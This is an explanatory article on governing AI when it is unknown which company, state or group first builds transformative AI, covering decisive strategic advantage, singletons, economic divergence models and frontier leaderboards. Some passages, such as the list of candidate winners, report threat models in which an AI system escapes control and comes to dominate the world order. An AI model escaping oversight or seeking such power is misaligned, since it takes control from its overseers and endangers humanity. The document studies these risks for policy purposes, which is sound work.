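# Governance under uncertainty about which actor first develops transformative AI

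## What is the problem, and which ideas does it rest on?

Companies in the United States and China are building AI systems whose abilities are only months apart. One of these companies, or a state or an alliance of states, may be the first to build AI that remakes the economy and shifts the balance of power between countries. Nobody knows which one it will be, but legislators, diplomats and company boards are already writing rules for AI, and the rules that survive will apply to the winner. Governance under uncertainty about the first developer concerns which rules the parties have reason to accept while each of them might still win or lose, and what could make those rules hold once somebody has won.

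The leading AI developers are close enough that it is uncertain which will build transformative AI first. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests of AI models into a single index, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. The lead among American models has been far less stable. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top place on the index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median time there was about seven weeks. A different company may well be leading by the time a rule aimed at today's leader takes effect.

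### The terms

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Any kind of AI system that has this effect counts.

Superintelligence is a narrower idea than transformative AI. It means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual field. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) picture cheap, generally intelligent machines that could replace almost all human labour, including scientific research. AI could be transformative without being superintelligent, since millions of copies of a system no smarter than a competent office worker might transform an economy if they cost little enough to run.

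Official language in the United States now blurs this distinction. In September 2026, Executive Order 14434 directed federal agencies to write "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in communications without legal force. *AI sẽ chốt ai thắng ai trong cạnh tranh chiến lược*, an article by Vietnam's national radio broadcaster, VOV, points out that the order does not mean machines have surpassed human intelligence. Because of the change, Washington and Beijing used different names when they announced regular talks on the technology that month. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council called them an "AI Dialogue", according to the texts printed in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In the research literature, "superintelligence" keeps its older meaning, and in that sense it does not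 yet exist.

An intelligence explosion is rapid AI progress caused by AI systems improving AI. A system good enough at AI research builds a better system, which is also better at AI research, and so on. The process speeds up if each improvement helps with the next one more than the remaining problems get harder, and peters out otherwise. Bostrom and his co-authors credit the idea to a 1965 paper by the mathematician I. J. Good. They think early superintelligent systems might start such a process by quickly building more advanced versions of themselves.

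Two further terms describe advantages of very different sizes that an actor can gain by being early. A first-mover advantage is any benefit that comes from developing the technology before rivals, whether or not it lasts. OpenAI had one with GPT-4 until competitors overtook it. The model led Epoch's index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, longer than any model since, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to achieve "complete world domination", as Bostrom put it in *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that made the term common.

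That wording leaves it unclear how to recognise such an advantage. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) quotes Bostrom's definition and tightens it by requiring the holder to have an effective countermeasure against every move its opponents could make. A country with the largest economy and the best hackers in the world could still fail this test, because a rival's nuclear missiles could destroy its cities. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) reaches the same condition by considering military power. It argues that superintelligence could give its first developer a decisive military advantage only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation credibly.

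*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that does nothing except enforce a few background conditions. It could also be a moral code, if the code spread everywhere and its followers enforced it on one another.

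A decisive strategic advantage is a capability that an actor holds, while a singleton is a way of organising the world, though people sometimes use the terms interchangeably. An actor with a decisive advantage could decline to use it, or could use it for a limited purpose and leave other governments in place. States could also form a singleton by treaty without any of them having dominated the rest.

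### Who wins, how much, and to what end

Much of the public argument about an AI race merges three separate uncertainties into one: who will be first, whether being first is decisive, and what the winner would do.

Sources disagree about who leads in AI now, let alone who will develop transformative AI first. According to Epoch, only American models have been at the frontier since 2023. VOV, citing Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, reports that American and Chinese models have repeatedly traded the lead since early 2025, and that the best American model was only about 2.7 percent ahead in March 2026. The two measures use different tests, so they can rank the same models differently. Neither measures each actor's chance of developing transformative AI, which does not exist yet. The first developer might also be an unfamiliar kind of actor, such as a government that has taken over a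 company's project, or several states working together.

Whether being first gives an actor a decisive advantage depends partly on what it builds. *The Manhattan Trap* treats superintelligence as the clearest case for a decisive military advantage, but adds that if transformative AI spread gradually through economies, as the technologies of the industrial revolution did, the leading state would not necessarily gain one. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) holds that even a superintelligent front-runner need not have a decisive advantage, since a small lead is usually not enough and knowledge spreads to other research teams. These works rely on analogies and assumptions about speed because the events they describe could not be observed, so people who agree on all the facts about today's models can still disagree about whether being first is decisive.

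The debate gives the least attention to uncertainty about what the winner would do, perhaps because most participants already have in mind a winner they trust or fear. In his 2005 note, Bostrom writes that a state, an elite group or a single person with a decisive technological lead might harm the rest of humanity or appropriate enormous resources, but that a good singleton could end dangerous arms races. The winning actor also might not get to decide what happens. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn write of a decisive advantage that goes to the first superintelligent AI "or the entity controlling that AI", and those may be different parties. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, raised the same worry in an essay of 22 November 2026, quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He finds it "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times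 smarter than people.

Some invented figures show the error in treating the three as one. Suppose a government puts the chance that a certain rival gets there first at 40 percent, the chance that being first would then be decisive at 30 percent, and the chance that this rival would use a decisive advantage to subjugate others at 50 percent. The chance of the outcome it fears is 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 6 percent. Saying "If they win the race, they will rule us" leaves out the last two factors and so treats the 6 percent chance as 40 percent. Six percent is still a large risk when the outcome might be permanent, so the lower figure doesn't justify doing nothing. Separating the factors also shows where a policy could help. Export controls affect who is first, nuclear deterrence affects whether being first is decisive, and treaties or company charters affect what the winner does.

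The three also depend on each other, so each estimate has to assume the ones before it. A sudden intelligence explosion would make the first developer's lead more likely to be decisive and leave that developer less time to find out whether it controls what it has built.

### How the idea developed

Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published his note on singletons in 2006, expanding on informal remarks from 2002. He argued that all possible singletons share the ability to solve coordination problems that a world of many independent powers may be unable to solve, and he listed arms races first. The main danger, he wrote, is that all the eggs are in one basket. When a single state goes bad today, others may overtake it or intervene, its people may emigrate, and flourishing societies elsewhere can inspire reform. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures,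 and it might last forever if its surveillance were good enough.

The note treats AI as one of several routes to a singleton. An agency with a decisive lead in AI or in molecular nanotechnology, the hypothetical engineering of matter atom by atom, could use its superiority to stop others from catching up. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that some singleton would eventually form, based on a historical trend from bands to chiefdoms to nation states and international bodies. That trend is weak support for a forecast, and he called the question open. He also remarked that if one party would otherwise win a decisive lead and take everything, a singleton set up beforehand could share the benefits more equally. Most of the later work includes the idea that arrangements made before anyone has won may be fairer than those a winner imposes.

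*Superintelligence* made AI the central topic and gave a chapter to whether the front-runner would gain a decisive strategic advantage. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique, reduces the book's argument to five steps: an intelligent system will try to improve its own intelligence under very general conditions; improvements to machine intelligence meet little resistance; an intelligence explosion follows; the system gains a decisive strategic advantage; and it then determines the fate of humanity. In this form, the argument fails if any one step is false. The critique also objects that Bostrom never defines intelligence in a measurable way.

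Readers disputed the link between a fast-improving project and world domination almost at once. In October 2014 an online reading group discussed Bostrom's chapter in a thread that Katja Grace (2014) opened with *Superintelligence 7*. One participant disputed the claim that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. He argued that the team would only have to match some well-chosen part of the world economy, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that a 1,000-fold rise would still leave the project smaller than the world's militaries, and that a firm that grew so rich would more probably have its assets confiscated by force than start seizing other people's. He still agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive advantage,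 especially if they surprised most of the world, but without such changes he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

In a policy paper first written in 2016 and published as a book chapter in 2020, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn assume that superintelligence may arrive this century and ask what governments and firms with very different outlooks should then want. They distinguish between concentration and permutation. Concentration means that wealth or influence becomes more unequal, in the extreme case until one nation, organisation or person controls everything. Permutation means that today's ranking stops predicting tomorrow's, so that even the most powerful may end up at the bottom. They do not claim that either is likely, only that extreme forms of both are more likely with superintelligence than without it. They argue for sharing the gains from advanced AI because nobody is sure when,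 where or by whom it will be developed. They also see a decisive advantage as more than a danger, because an actor who held one might be able to stabilise a world heading for a catastrophic failure of coordination.

From 2024 the vocabulary spread from philosophers to people with a stake in the race. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a survey of the positions, quotes the essay series *Situational Awareness*, in which former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner finds it plausible that with a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive". The survey also cites *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, which warns that a state with a monopoly on such AI could build an unshakeable totalitarian regime. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for a coalition of democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority".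 *The Manhattan Trap* quotes this as an example of the assumption behind racing.

The concept of a decisive strategic advantage has not become much clearer over time. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, still lists as open questions what such an advantage would look like, what level of intelligence it would take, and whether a project could gain one without violence, by persuasion alone. In practice, nobody can say how large a lead would be enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian discusses Amodei's claim that democracies can slow their AI development only by as much as they lead China. She asked people in Washington how far ahead is far ahead. None of them had a clear answer, and the policies they favoured implied that a larger lead is always better. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, go further and ask how real the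 race between the US and China is.

Governments are acting on these ideas while they are still unsettled. At a Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, President Trump called the United States the world leader in superintelligence and rejected "any form of globalist regulation" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). President Xi had said in July that AI should not be one country's "solo performance". The US Treasury Secretary said the two leaders agreed during the same visit that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, but VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement.

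## Could the first developer gain a decisive advantage?

AI companies' leads today last for weeks or months. A lead could become a decisive strategic advantage only if something widens it faster than rivals can close it, or if the leader does something irreversible while still ahead. AI might widen a lead by speeding up AI research or by making the leader's economy grow far faster than anyone else's. The leader might also use its time ahead to take scarce resources or to gain overwhelming military or cyber power. These routes can reinforce one another, but each depends on its own assumptions.

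### Routes from a short lead to a lasting one

Worldwide research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025). The labour AI systems could supply was growing far faster at the time. Each year, developers put about 4.5 times as much computing power into the largest training runs as the year before, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third, and improvements made after training were worth perhaps another factor of three. Together, these were equivalent to multiplying the computing power behind the best models more than thirtyfold a year. The paper argues that once AI labour rivals human labour in research, total research effort will grow much faster, and a century of technological progress could take less than a decade.

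Transformative AI would speed up research for everyone who has it, so it favours the first developer only if the others arrive noticeably later and cannot quickly copy what the leader has learned. Much depends on the length of the takeoff, the jump from human-level AI to superintelligence. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale writes that a takeoff of hours to weeks would leave the first project far ahead, while over months to years several projects could take off together and none would have a massive lead. He thinks the slower kind is more likely because today's language models need lengthy training. The speed-up would also be uneven. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics and computer science to accelerate more than drug development, where researchers must wait for experiments. A leader could therefore be far ahead in software while still waiting for test results on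 a new weapon.

The economic route starts from the same research boom and adds robots. In the *Situational Awareness* chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner thinks it plausible that fully automated labour would raise growth to tens of percent a year, so that within a decade at most the leaders' economies would be far larger than those of countries behind them.

Fast growth alone would not do this. If two economies both grow at 30 percent a year and one is a year ahead, the leader is 1.3 times as large as the follower this year and every year after. The ratio widens only if growth itself keeps accelerating. In a toy example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, the size of an economy at time t is e^(t²). An economy one unit of time ahead has size e^((t+1)²), so the ratio between the two is

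e^((t+1)²) ÷ e^(t²) = e^(2t+1)

At t = 0 the leader is 2.7 times as large as the follower. At t = 1 it is about 20 times as large, and at t = 2 about 150 times. The follower stays on the same path throughout, always one unit of time behind. If growth hit a ceiling, the follower would reach it one unit later and the ratio would fall to 1. In this example, the leader therefore has an enormous advantage for as long as growth keeps accelerating, but the head start alone does not make its dominance permanent.

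The first developer could gain a decisive advantage by seizing scarce resources. A leader that is briefly 20 times richer than its rivals might buy up or occupy things that later growth cannot reproduce, such as the best sites for power generation or the few factories that make advanced chips. MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn of races to grab resources beyond Earth. The seizure would be decisive only if the resource is limited, rivals have no substitute for it, and they are unable or unwilling to overturn the leader's claim. The last condition is the hardest for a company to meet because, as Christiano pointed out in the 2014 discussion of Bostrom's book, governments can confiscate its assets.

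The military route is the most direct. Aschenbrenner imagines swarms of autonomous drones, new weapons of mass destruction, impenetrable missile defences and hacking that cripples much of an adversary's forces. To gain an advantage this way, the leader has to turn designs into working weapons, build them in quantity and train its forces to use them before rivals respond. It also has to be willing to use them. Pimpale includes this willingness in his definition of a decisive strategic advantage, which requires both the ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop one's own. By this definition, a disease that killed 99 percent of humanity might give a terrorist group a decisive advantage but would not give one to a democracy.

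### When does an economic lead feed on itself?

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) models the economic route to a decisive advantage, including when economic forces erode a lead and when they widen it. A leader has a decisive economic advantage when AI capability, its use in the economy and investment reinforce one another until the follower has no feasible way to restore the balance. The term refers only to an advantage in resources, and the leader may have neither the means nor the wish to coerce anyone.

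The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, that both use artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that can do any work a person can. It tracks four gaps between them:

- technology: how good each bloc's AI is
- deployment: how much of the economy's work the AI does
- hardware: the chips, data centres and energy available to run it
- capital: all other machinery, buildings and equipment

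Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means parity and 4.6 means that the leader has a hundred times as much. The gap in income per person combines three of them:

income gap = 0.3 × capital gap + 0.7 × (technology gap + deployment gap)

If x, z and h stand for the gaps in technology, deployment and hardware, they change over time as follows:

change in x = λx·x + β × (the smaller of z and h)

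change in z = λz·z + ρ·x − τ × (any excess of z over h)

change in h = λh·h + μ × income gap

Each λ describes how a gap changes on its own. A negative value means the gap closes as rivals imitate and invest, and at −0.14 it halves in about five years. A positive λx means better AI helps its owner build still better AI, which is Sytsma's version of an intelligence explosion. The other terms link the gaps. Developers learn how to improve AI when it is widely used (β), better AI finds more uses (ρ), and a richer bloc can afford more hardware (μ). A shortage of hardware limits deployment (τ). The head start is a temporary push on all three gaps that lasts 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then fades.

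What happens after the push fades depends on whether the system is stable. When hardware is plentiful and capital adjusts quickly, the gaps close only if both of these conditions hold:

λx + λz < 0 and λx·λz > β·ρ

The left-hand condition fails if AI improves itself strongly enough to outweigh the forces that spread its use. The right-hand condition compares the speed of catching up (λxλz) with the strength of the loop between using AI and improving it (βρ). In an example that Sytsma calls a scaling wall, λx and λz are both −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. The speed of catching up is then 0.0625 and the strength of the loop is 0.005, so the lead fades. In his "development flywheel" example, λx and λz are both −0.2, and β and ρ are both 0.9. The strength of the loop is then 0.81 and the speed of catching up is 0.04, so the lead grows even though the technology keeps spreading to the follower.

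A shortage of chips or electricity slows the leader's deployment but may not stop the follower from falling further behind. The leader can spend its extra income on more hardware, learn from running more AI, and become richer still. If capital adjusts quickly, this loop widens the gaps between them whenever β·μ > λx·(λh + μ). When hardware is plentiful, slow-moving capital delays the divergence but cannot prevent it.

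Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, divided among the four lengths of head start and the two speeds of capital adjustment. The table gives the percentage of runs with each outcome.

| Head start | Capital adjusts | Gaps converge | Gaps diverge, but less than hundredfold by year 20 | Hundredfold income gap by year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | fast | 20.4 | 33.8 | 45.8 |
| 3 months | slowly | 23.6 | 37.6 | 38.8 |
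| 6 months | fast | 20.2 | 27.0 | 52.8 |
| 6 months | slowly | 22.2 | 33.0 | 44.8 |
| 12 months | fast | 20.6 | 22.8 | 56.6 |
| 12 months | slowly | 20.0 | 34.4 | 45.6 |
| 24 months | fast | 21.6 | 16.4 | 62.0 |
| 24 months | slowly | 20.2 | 21.4 | 58.4 |

About a fifth of the runs converge regardless of how long the head start is. A longer head start mostly makes divergence more extreme within the 20 years. In runs with the middle outcome, the leader is on average only about 30 percent richer at year 20. To go from parity to a hundredfold gap within 20 years, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower every year.

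Self-improving technology accounts for 96 percent of the hundredfold gaps, which take about ten years on average to appear. Nearly all the rest come from the hardware loop and take longer. Only two runs reached a hundredfold gap through the development flywheel alone, because a hardware shortage usually limits growing deployment.

### What can a follower do late in the day?

Sytsma also tested what happens if the follower acts only once the leader is five times richer. He applied two packages of measures to the runs that would otherwise reach a hundredfold gap. "Full-stack denial" combines tight controls on advanced chips with measures that stop the leader from turning its income into more hardware. "Ecosystem containment" uses technical standards, procurement rules and limits on platform access to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets.

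Neither denial nor containment does much once an intelligence explosion is under way. Denial prevents the hundredfold gap in 3 percent of cases in its weak form and 11.5 percent in its strong form, and where it fails, it delays the gap by about a year at most. Containment works in less than 1 percent of cases. Even when the follower acts early, strong denial succeeds only about a quarter of the time. Without an intelligence explosion, denial prevents the gap in 30 percent of cases when weak, 67.5 percent when medium and 93 percent when strong, while containment does so in 10 to 19 percent. The results without an explosion come from only about 80 runs, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the difference between the two situations is very large.

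The simulations do not model how a bloc with a fifth of the leader's income would impose such controls. It could impose them if it or its allies made the machines that the leader's chip factories need. Otherwise it might be unable to carry out the policy that works best.

### Why the percentages are not probabilities

The percentages in the table depend heavily on the ranges from which Sytsma drew his parameters, so they are not a forecast that the first developer of AGI has about an even chance of becoming a hundred times richer than its rival. He chose wide ranges because nobody knows the true values, and he made every value within a range equally likely. The self-improvement term λx ran from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62 percent of the runs had a self-improving technology from the start. All of those runs diverge, because in these ranges a positive λx always breaks a stability condition.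 Among the remaining runs, just over half converge.

This dependence is clearer when the runs are split by whether they included self-improving technology. About 78 percent of runs with it reached a hundredfold gap, compared with 5 to 6 percent of those without it. Assuming a 10 percent chance of this kind of self-improvement would lower the overall figure from 51 percent to about 13 percent. The model provides little evidence about which figure is closer to the truth, because the user has to supply the chance of self-improvement.

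The top of the range for λx, the strength of the intelligence explosion in the model, rests partly on a guess about how fast ideas spread to rivals. To get 0.5, Sytsma assumed that automating AI research would make software progress four times as fast, that only the leader could do it, that half of software progress matters for the quality of the leader's technology, and that rivals would be unable to copy a quarter of the speed-up. If rivals copied more, so that only a twentieth stayed with the leader, the same calculation would give about 0.1.

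Other assumptions in the model make dominance easier. The model assumes that AI replaces human labour perfectly, so no task that requires people holds the leader back. It also keeps its parameters constant for 20 years, and catching up never gets easier as the gap widens. Sytsma notes that if it did, some of the divergent runs would converge and others would settle at a large but finite gap. The model also leaves out new alliances and assumes that nobody misuses or loses control of the AI, although a leader whose AI turned against it would gain nothing from being ahead.

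A different simulation by RAND, covering 2025 to 2045, illustrates how much the starting assumptions matter. It suggests that embracing AI agents, systems that act on their own, could make an economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster. If one country gained that much every year and its rival gained nothing, its economy would roughly double relative to the rival's over 20 years, which is a large advantage but far less than a hundredfold one.

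### The case that the lead would leak away

People who doubt that a lead would last usually point first to imitation. *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, says that competitors keep entering the industry and copying one another's advances. It argues that AI improves continuously, with no threshold beyond which an advantage becomes decisive, and notes that the American lead has shrunk despite strict export controls on chips.

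This is good evidence about the present, when people do most of the research, but weaker evidence about a period when AI does. Suppose rivals need three months to copy an advance, and the leader's research then speeds up tenfold. In those three months the leader would make as much progress as it used to make in thirty months. Rivals could keep up only if AI sped up copying too, which it might, since they would have capable AI of their own. The leader could also make copying harder by keeping its best systems for internal use, though it would lose the revenue from selling them.

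Espionage can close a gap much faster than imitation, because a thief who copies a finished model gets all the progress in it at once. Pimpale recalls in his history of the idea that the Soviet atomic bomb programme drew on information from spies. But if the leader's AI is improving itself, a stolen copy is soon out of date unless the thief can improve it at the same speed, which takes hardware.

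Hardware limits are perhaps the strongest practical objection to a very sudden lead, because better software cannot by itself produce a factory. A working paper from the Hoover Institution (2026) lists the factors that matter, including chip factories, lithography machines (which print the circuits on chips), electricity, a few hundred elite engineers and data scientists, and the ability of capital markets to finance up to $9 trillion of investment over the next five years. Sytsma cites construction times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for a chip factory and 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data centre. Such delays give followers time, but they also protect whoever already has the most factories and data centres, as in the hardware loop in his model. So a hardware shortage helps the follower only if the leader does not control the scarce parts, or cannot buy more of them faster than the follower can.

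Nuclear weapons are a different kind of obstacle, because a follower that has them does not need to catch up to resist conquest. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that a military AGI would not protect its owner from an adversary's nuclear arsenal. Nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find and easier to launch than to stop, and one successful strike could do intolerable damage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, also questions whether winning the race would let the winner dominate the losers completely.

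Defenders of the military route reply that superintelligence could change these facts. According to Pimpale, deterrence depends on three things: leaders who are able and willing to retaliate, weapons that survive the first strike, and damage that the attacker cares about. An attacker could therefore try to kill the leadership before it gives the order, find every missile and submarine, or shelter its own population and shoot down whatever is launched. Aschenbrenner's impenetrable missile defence is an example of the last approach. All of these are imaginable, but any of them would have to work almost perfectly the first time, against an opponent who has spent decades preparing for a surprise attack. An opponent who saw such a system being built might also attack or sabotage it before it was ready.

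Deterrence is much less useful against the economic route. A country can deter an invasion with nuclear weapons, but a threat to start a nuclear war over a neighbour's growth rate would be hard to believe, even if that neighbour were becoming a hundred times richer. If the leader outgrows its rivals without attacking anyone, there may never be a point when retaliation makes sense for them, even though they lose influence every year.

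### From a technological lead to national power

A country could build AGI first and still end up worse off. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, provides a framework for identifying how the United States or China might gain or lose power and influence as AGI develops. It therefore leaves open whether the country that builds AGI first ends up stronger.

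The first developer could fall behind in deployment. The Cipher Brief argues that the economic advantage goes to whoever spreads AI through its industries first, and that China is probably ahead. Its evidence includes more than 700 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models, over 180,000 models derived from them by other developers, and China's 54 percent share of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024. These figures measure adoption, and a downloaded model may add little to output. But the argument fits Sytsma's equations, in which deployment raises income directly and also improves the technology. A follower with slightly worse AI but much wider use of it could overtake the first developer, and any decisive economic advantage would then go to someone else.

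Military strength does not automatically produce political results either. Perry World House points out that AGI would leave in place several of the constraints that keep powerful states from turning military capability into the outcomes they want, and might worsen some of them. Sytsma treats whether economic dominance would lead to political dominance as an open question that depends on institutions, deterrence and the choices of those in charge.

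The early Cold War is the closest historical case of a state with a temporary lead that might have been decisive. According to Pimpale, for some years only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them, and both sides knew that this would not last. Several hawks, including senior officers, wanted to attack before the Soviet Union caught up, but their plan never got past a strategy exercise. Eisenhower balked at the number of deaths, saying that "there just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." The American opportunity faded as the Soviet Union acquired bombers and then intercontinental missiles. The first actor with superintelligence might be able to disarm its rivals by hacking their systems, killing far fewer people, and would then have less reason to hold back.

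## Who might be first, and how well can that be predicted?

In the late 1940s everybody knew which country led in atomic weapons. The contest to build transformative AI is harder to read, partly because the candidates are of different kinds and one can sit inside another:

- A country or coalition. The United States and China are the usual two, but allied states could also pool their chips and researchers.
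- A company. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have models near the top, and Chinese developers such as Moonshot and Z.ai are some months behind.
- A small group inside a government, an army or a company, such as a president with a few loyal officials, or a chief executive with the engineers who run the strongest model.
- An AI system that escapes control. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a state with a decisive advantage could replace today's anarchy between states with a hierarchy, and that an escaped superintelligence might itself end up at the top.

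If the United States "wins", the power could still go to different people within it. A company might build transformative AI and keep control of it. The federal government might take over the project or start its own, and in 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence first. A president might use the system to bypass Congress and the courts, or a company's executives might use it to bypass the president. China would have lost in all of these cases, but American voters and rival American companies would be in a very different position in each.

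For now, AI companies hold the systems and most of the knowledge about them. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), details about the technology and its risks have come mainly from these companies, which the Trump administration has encouraged to police themselves. A government could therefore be slow to learn that a company in its own country had pulled far ahead.

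### How firm is anyone's lead?

Countries have been easier to rank than companies. The United States has led Epoch AI's index continuously since 2023.

A prediction that the leading company would stay ahead would usually have failed within months. The 17 changes at the top since February 2024 slightly overstate the turnover among companies, because they count models. Globaia, which charts the same index by laboratory, counts 12 changes between laboratories since March 2023. If both counts rest on the same scores, at least five of the changes came when a company overtook its own earlier model. Even so, Epoch AI found that the longest stay at the top after GPT-4's, by OpenAI's o1, lasted only a little over three months. Companies can also regain the lead. Anthropic had last led with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, and returned to first place two years later when Claude Fable 5 scored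 161 against 160 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, ProPakistani reported.

A one-point difference on this index means very little. The table shows the scores, with margins of error, that Epoch AI listed in spring 2026 for a leading model from each of five developers.

| Developer | Model | Score | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | 155.8 to 167.5 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 154.4 to 164.9 |
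| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 153.1 to 164.1 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 | 151.5 to 163.7 |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 148.4 to 159.3 |

The four American intervals mostly overlap, and the upper end of Moonshot's overlaps the lower end of OpenAI's. The models are scored on many of the same tests, so their errors may be correlated, which would make the ranking more reliable than the intervals suggest. Even so, a three-point lead is weak evidence that one company is closer than another to transformative AI.

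The ranking also depends on which skill is measured. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the overall index with 166, two points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, according to Epoch AI's *Jaeho Lee*, a page of one researcher's findings. Astra set a record in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. If transformative AI comes from systems that write the code for better systems, the software score may matter more than the overall one.

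Computing power may not be a better guide to who will be first. Epoch AI estimates that the American company xAI used about 86 times as much computation to train Grok 4 as Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5, though it labels its Grok figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out about six months later and scored slightly higher, at 148.2 against 147.4. Even if the Grok figure is several times too high, the comparison suggests that a follower can match an earlier developer's model with far less computation. It doesn't show that a follower could take the lead with so little. Chips also matter after training, since a developer with more of them can run more AI researchers at once.

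A newcomer could also build on an existing model. Some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone with enough hardware can download and modify. Epoch AI finds that the best of these have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, although in October it put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. A state without a strong AI company could therefore begin only months behind. To stay that close, it would have to learn to improve the model as fast as the leaders improve theirs.

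How well any of this predicts who will be first depends on how long transformative AI takes to arrive. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, who gave a 50 percent chance that AI could outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimated timelines have since shortened quickly, and many people now expect such AI within a decade. If it came next year, today's leaders would be the obvious favourites. Over ten years, the lead could change dozens of times at the recent rate, and the winner might be a company that does not exist yet, just as Anthropic did not exist until 2021.

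### What the public rankings miss

Epoch AI can rank only the models it has results for, and companies keep some of their best models private. The most detailed outside study of such models is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of AI, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic had three recent unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which had finished training in July, August to September, and September to October respectively.

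On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, which thezvi's blog post *Fable and Mythos 5.2* identifies as a variant of Model 3. The release came roughly two months after Model 3's training ended. METR had tested an early version that was better at AI research than the released one, and Anthropic kept Model 4 internal. Models have typically stayed in the lead for about seven weeks, so the lead could change privately before the public ranking reflects the previous change.

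AI-assisted research may also be widening leads that outsiders cannot see. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic now improves its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the speed-up. It attributes about 80 percent of it to the use of AI, but calls that share very uncertain.

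Suppose two companies start level, then one doubles its pace while the other's stays the same. After a year, the faster company would be a year ahead, meaning the slower one would need another year to reach the same point. If the faster company worked at 1.3 times its old pace, its lead would be less than four months; at 3 times, it would be two years. METR's range therefore covers both an ordinary lead and one about twice as long as OpenAI had with GPT-4.

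Rivals may have sped up as well, in which case the gap would grow more slowly or not at all. METR studied only Anthropic, and OpenAI says it is making strong progress toward an AI researcher of its own. METR also warns that its measure may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure in informal polls, estimating that the newest internal model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Infobae reports that METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, because employees gave them with little thought and speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

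The speed-up surprised some people who follow the field closely, but not all. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. thezvi was not surprised, and notes that people inside the companies had already been giving loud warnings. Outsiders still cannot check the result. METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to verify but thinks that publishing the details would give others a roadmap.

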